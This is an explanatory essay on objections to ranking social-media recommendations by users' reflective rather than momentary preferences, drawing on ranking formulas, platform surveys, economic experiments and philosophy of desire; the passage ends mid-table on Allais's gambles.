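# Objections to ranking recommendations by what people want on reflection

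## What a recommender can learn about what people want

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and decides which of them to show to a user. Examples include the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage. Recommenders on social platforms learn mostly from behaviour, such as what people click, watch, like and share. Critics of this practice want recommenders to follow what people want on reflection, after they have thought about it. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have objected to this proposal, and much of the argument is about what a recommender can find out about its users.

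Suppose a user tells a video app that they want fewer gossip clips and more history, then watches gossip for an hour later that evening. The request may have been sincere and the viewing a lapse, or the request may have been insincere. The user may also have grown tired and wanted something different from what they had wanted earlier. The company's records fit all three explanations, but the software that ranks the next day's clips still has to give some weight to both the request and the viewing.

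### How a ranker scores an item

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, takes from Thorburn and colleagues a description of recommendation in which ranking is the third of four stages. First, moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. Ranking scores each of these, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that a single creator does not fill the top of it.

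The score comes from a value formula. The engagement part of the simplified version that Brown reproduces looks like this:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time)

P(like) is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will like this item, and the other P terms work the same way. Dwell time is the time the user spends on the item. The multipliers are weights that the company chooses. Ordering items by a sum of this kind is called engagement ranking. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, so the full version also subtracts points for the probability that an item comes from a fake account, is low-quality news or is clickbait.

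Those weights are for illustration, but X published real ones in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In August 2026 it released a much larger body of code, which includes the parameters it uses to weight different signals, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A walk-through of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link 20. Each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004.

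The weights in such a list reflect how rare each action is as well as what the company values. They multiply predicted probabilities, and people copy links far less often than they tap "like", so copying a link needs a large weight to affect the score much. Some weights do express a choice about what the feed is for. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20, which favours posts by mutual contacts that the viewer will probably answer.

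Suppose that two clips reach the ranking stage that evening. The predictions below are made up, with dwell time in minutes and points in brackets. The last term, which is new, is the probability that the user would say, if asked, that the clip matches their interests.

| Term | Weight | Gossip clip | History clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 1 | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| P(comment) | 3 | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.02 (0.06) |
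| P(share) | 10 | 0.02 (0.20) | 0.02 (0.20) |
| Expected dwell time | 4 | 0.50 (2.00) | 0.40 (1.60) |
| **Engagement score** | | **2.42** | **1.98** |
| P(favourable survey answer) | 2 | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.70 (1.40) |
| **Score with survey term** | | **3.02** | **3.38** |

The gossip clip scores higher on engagement alone, almost entirely because the model predicts that the user will watch it for six seconds longer. Adding the survey term puts the history clip ahead, but only because the term's weight is above 1.1. At a weight of 1, the gossip clip would still lead by 2.72 to 2.68. A company can therefore truthfully say that it takes account of what users tell it and still produce the same feed as before.

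### Four kinds of preference

The survey line in the table draws on stated preferences, which people report when asked, while the lines above it draw on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour such as clicks or watch time. Stated-preference ranking orders items by what users say they want to see, or by a prediction of what they would say.

It is hard to infer what people want from their behaviour. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on the next for twelve seconds, and gives several possible explanations. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, or thinks videos of that kind are a waste of time. He may have hate-watched it, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. The log entry is the same in every case. With enough data, a model can still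 predict very well that he will stop again, but that prediction doesn't show whether he would be glad to.

A second pair of terms distinguishes preferences by the person's state of mind. A momentary preference is what someone wants while choosing or scrolling, and a reflective preference is what they want after thinking it over. Reflective preferences include second-order desires, or what a person wants to want, which some philosophers treat as a mark of the true self.

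Both stated and revealed preferences can be either impulsive or reflective, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse. A viewer who taps "2 out of 5" between clips has stated a preference, but may have given it no more thought than a click. Someone who decides over a weekend to unfollow every gossip account and subscribe to a history channel has revealed a reflective preference through behaviour alone. The request in the example is a stated preference. It is also reflective if the user made it after some thought about how they spend their evenings, but not if they made it out of momentary irritation at one stupid clip.

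Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) set an even higher standard in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*. They contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Few people ever choose under those conditions, so someone has to reconstruct considered preferences rather than simply collect them in a survey.

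### Where platforms ask

Platforms have asked users for their opinions for years. Lada, Wang and Yan explained in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) that Facebook surveyed people on whether a post had been worth their time, and used the answers to help decide how to combine its predictions of likes, comments and other actions into one score. According to Lazar and colleagues, the value models that produce such scores on large platforms now usually combine predicted engagement with survey-based signals of quality and the outputs of classifiers that detect policy violations.

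The fullest recent account is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Every day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks a single question, how well the video that just played matches the viewer's interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers group the answers into two classes and train a small model to predict the class. The final value formula uses this prediction to give videos with high predictions a modest boost and to demote those with low ones.

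Meta also used the survey to check its earlier rules of thumb for inferring interests. Their precision was 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as matching a user's interests did so according to the user. The new model's precision was 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong.

Very few users answer the question about any given video, so the formula nearly always uses a predicted answer. The small model bases this prediction on the main ranking model's forecasts of what the user will do, the user's past behaviour and the content of the video. A platform that ranks by stated preference in this way still depends on behavioural data at almost every step.

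Engineers tend to trust survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls questionnaire data sparse but high-quality, on the ground that it directly reflects the user's true satisfaction. That is an assumption, since survey answers have biases of their own. The Facebook question is also narrow. It asks whether a video matched the user's interests, seconds after it has played, and a person may have an interest in gossip that they would rather not indulge.

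Buttons are an older way for users to tell a recommender what they want. Meta has described a Show More / Show Less control and options to hide or snooze posts, and its systems also treat an early exit from a recommended video as a sign of disinterest. On X, "not interested" is one of the sixty or so actions the model predicts. Pressing the button gives the model an example to learn from, and later posts lose points in proportion to the predicted chance that this viewer would press it again. An earlier version of the formula weighted such negative feedback heavily, so the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the algorithm what they did not want.

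In 2026 platforms began to accept requests in ordinary language. A step toward this was Instagram's Your Algorithm, a list of topics that the app infers from a user's activity and that the user can edit. Instagram tested it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, and brought it to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026).

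On 13 October 2026 Meta announced a version for Facebook that covers the main feed and Reels. Users can add or remove topics, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt. Tapping "Interested" or "Not interested" may now also bring up a question about what they liked or disliked, which they can answer in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

A typed sentence can express things that a tap cannot, such as "more history, but nothing about the world wars", and can include a reason. Yet the new controls are not built especially for reflection. Meta promises recommendations that adapt within the same session to reflect "what matters to you right now", according to the announcement quoted at length in Sunil (2026), *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. As described, the prompt lets people state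 a preference faster and more precisely, but that preference may well be momentary. Lazar and colleagues, writing before the Facebook launch, also noted that typically only a small minority of users adopt the controls that platforms offer. The company must infer what everyone else wants from their behaviour and perhaps an occasional survey answer.

### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

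None of this settles what should happen after the hour of gossip. In *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (2026), Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what platforms do when an instruction conflicts with the behaviour that follows it. He reports that, according to Meta, Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Hutchinson adds in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) that this includes giving a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period.

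The made-up numbers from earlier show how combining a typed request with a dwell forecast can override the request. If the survey term stands in for the request, the history clip leads the gossip clip by 3.38 to 3.02. The user then watches gossip for an hour, and the model raises its dwell forecast for the gossip clip from 0.50 to 0.60 minutes. That adds 0.40 points, which puts the gossip clip back on top at 3.42. Six more seconds of expected viewing have outweighed the request, although the user hasn't withdrawn it and nobody at the company has decided that it should lapse.

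If the instruction worked as a filter, it would remove gossip clips before scoring began, and a high predicted dwell time could not bring them back. Trattner wants something close to this for explicit corrections. He distinguishes training a profile through behaviour from correcting it on purpose, and gives the example of a reader who spends two weeks on articles about a friend's suspected illness. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing articles about the disease. He thinks a pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, so reading one related article should not end it early.

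European law requires less. By his account, the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, but lets the company decide the order of precedence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that user feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

Trattner's rule treats an hour of voluntary viewing as no evidence that the user has changed their mind. That is reasonable for the reader with the healthy friend, but less obviously so for somebody who banned gossip in January and has enjoyed it every night since. Trattner applies the rule only to explicit pauses and removals, and writes that softer "show less" requests may remain adaptive if their meaning is clear. "Fewer gossip clips and more history" is a softer request, so the hour of gossip could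 count against it even under his rule.

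## The case for ranking by what people want on reflection

Reformers who want recommenders to follow reflective preferences argue that the request for history should count for more than the hour spent on gossip. Their argument starts from a distinction that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in a 1971 article about free will.

### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt argued that the structure of the will distinguishes persons from other creatures. As course notes from Pomona College set out his definitions, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

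Frankfurt illustrates the difference with the example of a doctor who wants to know what his addicted patients' cravings feel like. The doctor wants to have the craving, but he doesn't want it to move him to take the drug. Similarly, someone can wish they loved opera without wanting a ticket for tonight, so wishing for different tastes doesn't by itself mean wanting different recommendations.

The unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. He also has a second-order volition because, according to a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. He takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thinks this addict can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. A "wanton" addict feels the same conflict but has no preference about which desire he acts on, and a willing addict is delighted to be addicted.

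Three people who each watch an hour of gossip could differ in the same way. One wishes they had resisted the clips, the second has never thought about it, and the third is glad to enjoy gossip. On Frankfurt's account, only the first watched against their own will.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, not about what other people ought to put in front of the addict. Brown applies Frankfurt's distinction to recommenders. He uses the term "volitional alignment" for agreement between the desires a person acts on and the desires they endorse, and treats it as one dimension of authenticity, or being true to oneself. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants the job enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire. Anyone who inferred her preferences from her attendance would wrongly conclude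 that she was content as a lawyer.

Brown argues that recommenders foster volitional misalignment by design, because the behaviour they mainly rely on does not show which desires a person endorses. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot infer people's preferences from their choices alone and also need other sources, such as introspection and discussion. Brown adds that a pause like the twelve-second one in his example is not even a considered choice.

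Other critics accuse platforms of deliberate manipulation. Brown cites work by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum on a leaked Facebook strategy document that described how the company could work out when young people felt stressed, anxious or useless. His own complaint is that even a company that sincerely wanted to serve its users' endorsed desires would fail if it learned about them only from clicks and watch time.

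Schuster and Lazar (2024) give an everyday example in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, in a passage that Brown quotes. A person may be susceptible to headlines such as "she was famous in the 90s, see what she looks like now" but prefer not to be, because they care about getting things done, reading accurate and important information and spending less time on screens. Each click makes the recommender more likely to show such headlines, but doesn't reveal that the person would rather not be drawn to them.

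Schuster and Lazar also regard deciding what to attend to as a moral skill, which people develop through practice and feedback. People who leave those decisions to a recommender may lose that practice, even if it directs them to the right things. This worry would remain even if a feed followed its users' considered wishes perfectly, because they still wouldn't be making the choices themselves.

Brown's premises do not quite establish misalignment by design. A recommender with no information about which desires its users endorse will still satisfy some of those desires by luck, and it would satisfy most of them if people stayed longest with the content they endorsed. Reformers therefore need a reason to think that pursuing engagement moves a feed away from what users endorse. A mathematical model of scrolling provides such a reason and shows when it does not apply.

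### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host means well, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl. The platform in their model also tries only to make its users happy, and it harms them by assuming that people who stay longer are happier.

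Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user into an impulsive self, which they call system 1, and a reflective self, which they call system 2. The user sees one item at a time. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the risk of getting stuck there.

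Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self does still want more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user carries on regardless. They call this moreishness.
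- W is what the reflective self would gain by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The reflective self gets nothing from these items and loses W on each. Adding the two phases together gives:

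Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility of the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula comes out negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

In a made-up example, a feed has v = 2, q = 0.8, p = 0.5 and W = 1. The reflective self wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The user then views one item more than that, and the reflective self loses 1. The session lasts six items and is worth 4 to the reflective self.

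Suppose the platform adds clips that are harder to stop watching but no more valuable, so that p rises to 0.75. The overrun grows from one item to three. The session lengthens to eight items, but its value to the reflective self falls to 2.

Suppose instead that the new clips are harder to stop watching and also better, so that p rises to 0.75 and v rises to 3. The overrun is again three items, so the session still lasts eight items. But each of the five wanted items now brings a gain of 2, so the session's value rises to 7.

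| Feed | v | p | Session length | Utility of the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder to stop and better | 3 | 0.75 | 8 | 7 |

A company that measures only session length would adopt either change, because both lengthen sessions from six items to eight. If it keeps raising p alone, sessions reach ten items when p is about 0.83. At that point the reflective self gains nothing from the app, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the level that makes sessions longest leaves the reflective self with a utility of exactly zero. The company sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey".

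This is the mechanism missing from Brown's argument, though it does not operate everywhere. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that optimizing for engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Engagement can also be misleading even when the impulsive self plays no part, if content has a longer span but a lower value. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

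The platform therefore has to find out which kind of content it has. It can ask users how much they want to watch and compare their answers with how much they do watch. In both altered feeds above, users want five items and watch eight, a sign of high moreishness. The platform can't tell from that comparison which feed is better for them, so it would also need to ask how satisfied they were. It can also change the design and see how viewing changes. If autoplay raised the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of educational science videos, the platform could reasonably conclude that gossip was more moreish.

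Kleinberg and colleagues would use surveys to learn where engagement is a good guide and where it isn't. They do not propose to replace behavioural data with surveys, which will always be rarer and more expensive. Their reform is more cautious than ranking everything by what users say they want, and it would keep engagement ranking wherever engagement and survey answers agree.

### Why a feed of worthwhile items can fail

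Some reformers want recommenders simply to show whatever people value most on reflection. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) illustrates how this can go wrong with a story about one of its authors, who joined Netflix when it still mailed DVDs. The author first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and returned the disc unwatched four months later. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

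Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay, whereas Anwar and colleagues study which item they choose. In their model every item has some enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user compares the recommended items with something outside the platform and picks the option with the highest score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

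Here λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose it is 0.25, and the user's alternative this evening is online gambling, which has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 6 and so scores 4.5. A history documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores only 3.5, so a user who is offered the documentary gambles instead and gains nothing. A popular science show with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6 scores 5.75, so the user watches it and gains 5.

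The model also implies that an extra recommendation can do harm. If the platform adds a cat video with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 10, the video scores 7.75 and beats the science show, so the user's gain drops from 5 to 1. In an ordinary model of choice, the user could ignore the cat video.

Anwar and colleagues propose that a platform recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will turn it down and do something else. The best recommendation then depends on what the user would do instead. For a student who ought to be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be a dull video that sends them back to their books, or no video at all.

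They tested the rule in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, and it produced more enrichment than four simpler methods. But when the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives elsewhere, ranking by clicks beat ranking by users' ratings and even ranking by enrichment, because it kept people away from those worse alternatives. A company that ranked only by what people value on reflection could therefore leave its users worse off by that standard.

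The rule also did best in a simulation based on MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens does not record which recommended films a viewer passed over, so Anwar and colleagues had to reconstruct those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, and then simulated viewers who chose as their model predicts. The result shows that the rule works if real people choose that way, but it is not evidence that they do. For reactions from actual users, Anwar and colleagues cite an audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, which compared engagement ranking with stated preferences.

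Their method also assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. Without this assumption, the platform could not use ratings to separate enrichment from temptation.

### Evidence from time limits

Both models assume that people consume things against their better judgement. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much people do this. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time and completed four surveys at three-week intervals. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

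The researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the participant could not override it immediately. Nobody received money for setting one. Even so, 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

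People who expect to break their own plans may want such a tool and even pay for it, while people who always follow their plans don't need it because they can just put the phone down. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

In a separate random draw, a quarter of participants were offered about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow.

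To estimate the total effect of self-control problems, they built a model in which people using an app act as if each unit of use were worth more than they thought beforehand. The researchers call this extra value temptation, and they assumed that the time limits had removed all of it. Removing temptation directly accounts for the 22-minute reduction, but it would also weaken habits, so use would fall further over time. The model predicts a total reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use.

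More than half of those 48 minutes therefore come from the model's account of habits. That account depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade, although most alternatives the researchers tried gave larger effects. The experiment also took place at the start of the pandemic, with people who had chosen to take part, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. The tool would probably have had less effect if an app had merely offered it in a menu. But the estimated effect of self-control problems rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population.

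The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by the same economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A feed that treated every long session as a lapse in self-control would be wrong about many of these people.

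People can use social media apps more than they would like and still benefit from them a great deal. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of a single platform's value to American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The experiment's main limitation for the argument about ranking is that it measured time spent, not reactions to individual posts. A person who wants to spend less time on Instagram may be happy with what it shows them. The result supports the claim that people spend more time than they want to, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, but it doesn't show which items they would rather not have seen.

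In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest how researchers could find out. They call a feature addictive if users would reject it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. They call it merely engaging if it is so entertaining that people would want to allow themselves more of it in future. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend. The same test would work for gossip clips, and a platform that ranked by reflective preference would need the answers. They say more research on the distinction would be useful for policy and litigation.

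### Which self counts

Every step in this case depends on a standard for what a person really wants. Brown writes that our second-order desires constitute who we really are, even when they fail to direct our will. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might describe a user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones. Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as whatever users genuinely wish to optimise. Allcott and colleagues measure overuse against what people would have chosen in advance.

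These standards can lead to different results. Someone who decides on Sunday to watch an hour of gossip on Friday has chosen in advance, but may never have asked whether they want to be a person who enjoys gossip. Someone else may set a time limit only because they need more sleep, and have no objection to anything in their feed. A reformer could accept the evidence from time limits but doubt that a desire about a desire has any special authority. Frankfurt took up this doubt in later work.

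Under all of these standards, when a person's reflective preference conflicts with a momentary one, the reflective preference counts as what the person wants and the momentary one as an obstacle to getting it.

In the model of the two selves, items also give the impulsive self a utility of its own, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out when they calculate whether the user is better off. In the worked example, the feed that was harder to stop watching added two unwanted items to the session and lowered the reflective self's utility by 2. If each of those items gave the impulsive self a pleasure worth 1.5, and that pleasure counted as the user's own, the two items would bring a net gain of 1. Reformers leave this pleasure out because they assume that the reflective self represents the whole person, which is the premise that critics dispute.

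## The case for counting choices made in the moment

Defenders of momentary choice can admit that people waste evenings, fall for silly headlines and stay up too late. They claim that when someone asks for history on Sunday and wants gossip on Thursday night, both wants belong to that person. Anyone who thinks the Sunday want should take priority needs an argument beyond calling it reflective.

A defender of momentary choice need not assume that people want whatever they watch, and can agree with Brown that a twelve-second pause proves very little. The two disagree about the evenings when somebody really did want the gossip.

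### A company looks for a metric

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the dispute as a conversation among executives of a fictional company, Gamaface, whose software advises 3 billion people on what to do next. The chief executive wants a metric that all the company's services can optimise. Randy, a libertarian who designs its information systems, sees nothing wrong with the present method. He argues that if people spend every spare second on cat videos, the company should give them more, and that they will stop watching if they don't like the videos. Harald, a user researcher, answers that people are slaves to simple reward functions, which the company knows how to exploit. Nichola, the ethicist, would nudge everyone toward poetry.

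Nichola then asks about somebody who wishes they read more poetry but keeps watching cat videos. Randy says people have to live with their failure to meet their own ideals. Harald points out that Randy has just admitted people sometimes do things they don't really want to do. Randy then makes a stronger argument, granting that people may be conflicted but asking what entitles anyone else to decide which desire should prevail.

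Each of the three proposes a metric.

| | What the company would optimise | How it would collect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Randy | Engagement with options that people say they prefer | Behaviour, plus an occasional question, from 1 to 10, on how far users are doing what they most want to do, given their options |
| Harald | Low regret | Users look back over a timeline of their activities and rate how closely each matches what their ideal self would do |
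| Nichola | The experience of similar but wiser users, or fit with a chosen philosophy of life | Data from older users set the defaults for younger ones, or users pick a philosopher, religion or ideology to guide the system |

Randy's metric goes beyond engagement ranking because it includes a stated preference. He expects addicts to answer that they are not doing what they most want, which would correct for addiction. That would probably work for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but it would miss someone who most wants the next clip at that moment and minds it only the next day.

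Randy finds Harald's idea of an ideal self repellent, for three reasons. He thinks it doesn't matter what people would have chosen under ideal conditions, whatever those conditions might be. He thinks it is disrespectful to override a person's present desires to serve desires that somebody has inferred. And he thinks the messiness of human life is part of what makes it worth living. He complained earlier that people don't want to live like saints, and some evidence supports him, since people can also regret having had too little pleasure.

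Nichola agrees with him about regret, but for different reasons. Someone who regrets the life they chose might have regretted the alternative even more, and people without regrets may not know what they missed. Her proposals are open to the charge of elitism that Randy has made from the start.

Lyngs and colleagues argue that every metric contains assumptions about human nature and the good life, and that few decisive arguments favour any one metric. But they reject the conclusion that all metrics are equally good, and say that equating true preference with clicks or time spent is clearly worse than the alternatives. They would let users choose among systems built on Randy's, Harald's and Nichola's ideas. Users would still make that choice at a particular moment and in a particular mood, so Randy's question applies to it too and remains unanswered.

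### What a Netflix engineer could not measure

Vendrov and Nixon complained in *Aligning recommender systems as cause area* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that popular recommenders optimise for easily measured things that correlate only weakly with what users care about. Ted Sanders, who was working on Netflix's recommender, replied that he didn't know what it meant for a recommender to be aligned with its users' interests. Without a way to measure alignment, he could not tell whether anyone was making progress. He was sure only that Netflix and YouTube met the low standard of giving recommendations people prefer to random ones.

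In a second comment he listed the difficulties. People say they want uplifting documentaries but watch reality TV and crime shows. Only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, because each app is a tiny part of their day and they don't want to work on improving it. He also imagined Netflix serving what people say they want and losing subscribers as a result. He thought it was unclear whether that would mean their true preference was not to subscribe.

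Sanders noted that Netflix has a financial incentive to maximise subscriptions, not viewing, so in theory it departs from what people want only if their own spending does too. A monthly payment is better evidence than a click, since people can decide whether to cancel when they are calm. But it reflects their judgement of the service as a whole. In the worked example of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making the feed harder to stop cut its value to the reflective self from 4 to 2. A user who paid a fee worth 1 would keep paying. Netflix could therefore make its service much worse for people before its revenue fell, and a platform funded by advertising doesn't have even this check.

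### What people know when they choose

Choices made in the moment can draw on information that survey answers lack. However carefully people think about a standing instruction, they have to imagine the evenings it will cover. A user who asks for history documentaries on Sunday doesn't know that Thursday will bring a ten-hour shift, a headache and a sister on the sofa who can't stand documentaries. On Thursday they know all this and choose accordingly. The platform may infer tiredness from the hour, but it has no record of the sister.

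Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, gives this argument some support from psychology. The hungrier people are, the more they attend to how filling a snack is. He suggests that this results from a general mechanism that directs attention to whatever is currently important, and a hungry person has good reason to be alert to food. A similar mechanism may draw an exhausted person to undemanding clips.

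But such knowledge doesn't extend very far into the future. Sugden also discusses an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, although the time of delivery was the same. They couldn't tell from their present hunger how hungry they would be next week. A ranker that fills next week's feed based on Thursday's viewing similarly applies a choice that suited Thursday to later evenings, though on Thursday the user knew no more about those evenings than they had on Sunday.

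Choosing what to watch also means giving up other uses of the time. Someone who spends an hour on gossip can't spend it on history or sleep, whereas someone who ticks "more history" gives up nothing and need not watch any of it. Economists have long trusted behaviour over talk for this reason. How strong the reason is depends on whether people consider what they are giving up. Someone who sits down to a two-hour film probably has, but someone watching clips on autoplay gives up a few seconds at a time and may never consider the total.

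Some choices that require giving something up are made in advance. People who set time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment gave up some of their later viewing, so the argument for trusting choices that involve a sacrifice is a reason to trust those limits too.

### The inner rational agent

Reformers can reply that tired and hurried people make mistakes, and that a platform should work out what they would have preferred without errors of reasoning, information or self-control. Economists call this preference purification. In *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The "considered" preferences of Lazar and colleagues are a milder version of the same idea.

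Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people may have no underlying preferences to reconstruct. They begin with choices that depend on something apparently irrelevant. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked about selling it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given the mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

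Purification has to answer that question, so its advocates assume that people have a ranking that stays the same in every context, and that lapses of attention or self-control keep their choices from matching it. Infante and colleagues say that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. They use the term "inner rational agent" for the supposed capacity to reach the same ranking in every context when no errors intervene, and they don't accuse anyone of believing that such an agent literally exists.

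To test the assumption, they imagine Joe in a cafeteria, where he takes either the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings, plus the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of an IBM supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If reasoning showed that the fruit was better, he would take it.

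Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct formula for combining health and enjoyment. If there isn't one, reasoning may not settle the choice even for someone who reasons perfectly. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and they can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it, so its position may still influence his choice.

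A defender of purification might identify the inner agent with what psychologists call system 2, the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Infante and colleagues answer that system 2 evolved later than system 1 and seems mainly to help when system 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to rank every option without system 1's help. But they concede that a two-part model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Such a model probably also suits some heavy users of social media.

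Sugden also argues that psychologists can fully explain why the position of the cake matters without referring to a "true" preference. Position directs attention, and attention affects the weight of each attribute. Anyone who added a true preference to this explanation would have to say which distribution of attention is correct. Equal attention to every attribute can't be the standard, because it isn't clear whether health and slimness are one attribute or two.

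### What reflection did for Savage

People can reason their way out of an inconsistency. Infante and colleagues discuss the case of Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who had to choose between gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The prizes, in thousands of dollars, depend on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Tickets | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
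| 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 2–11 | 500 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 12–100 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

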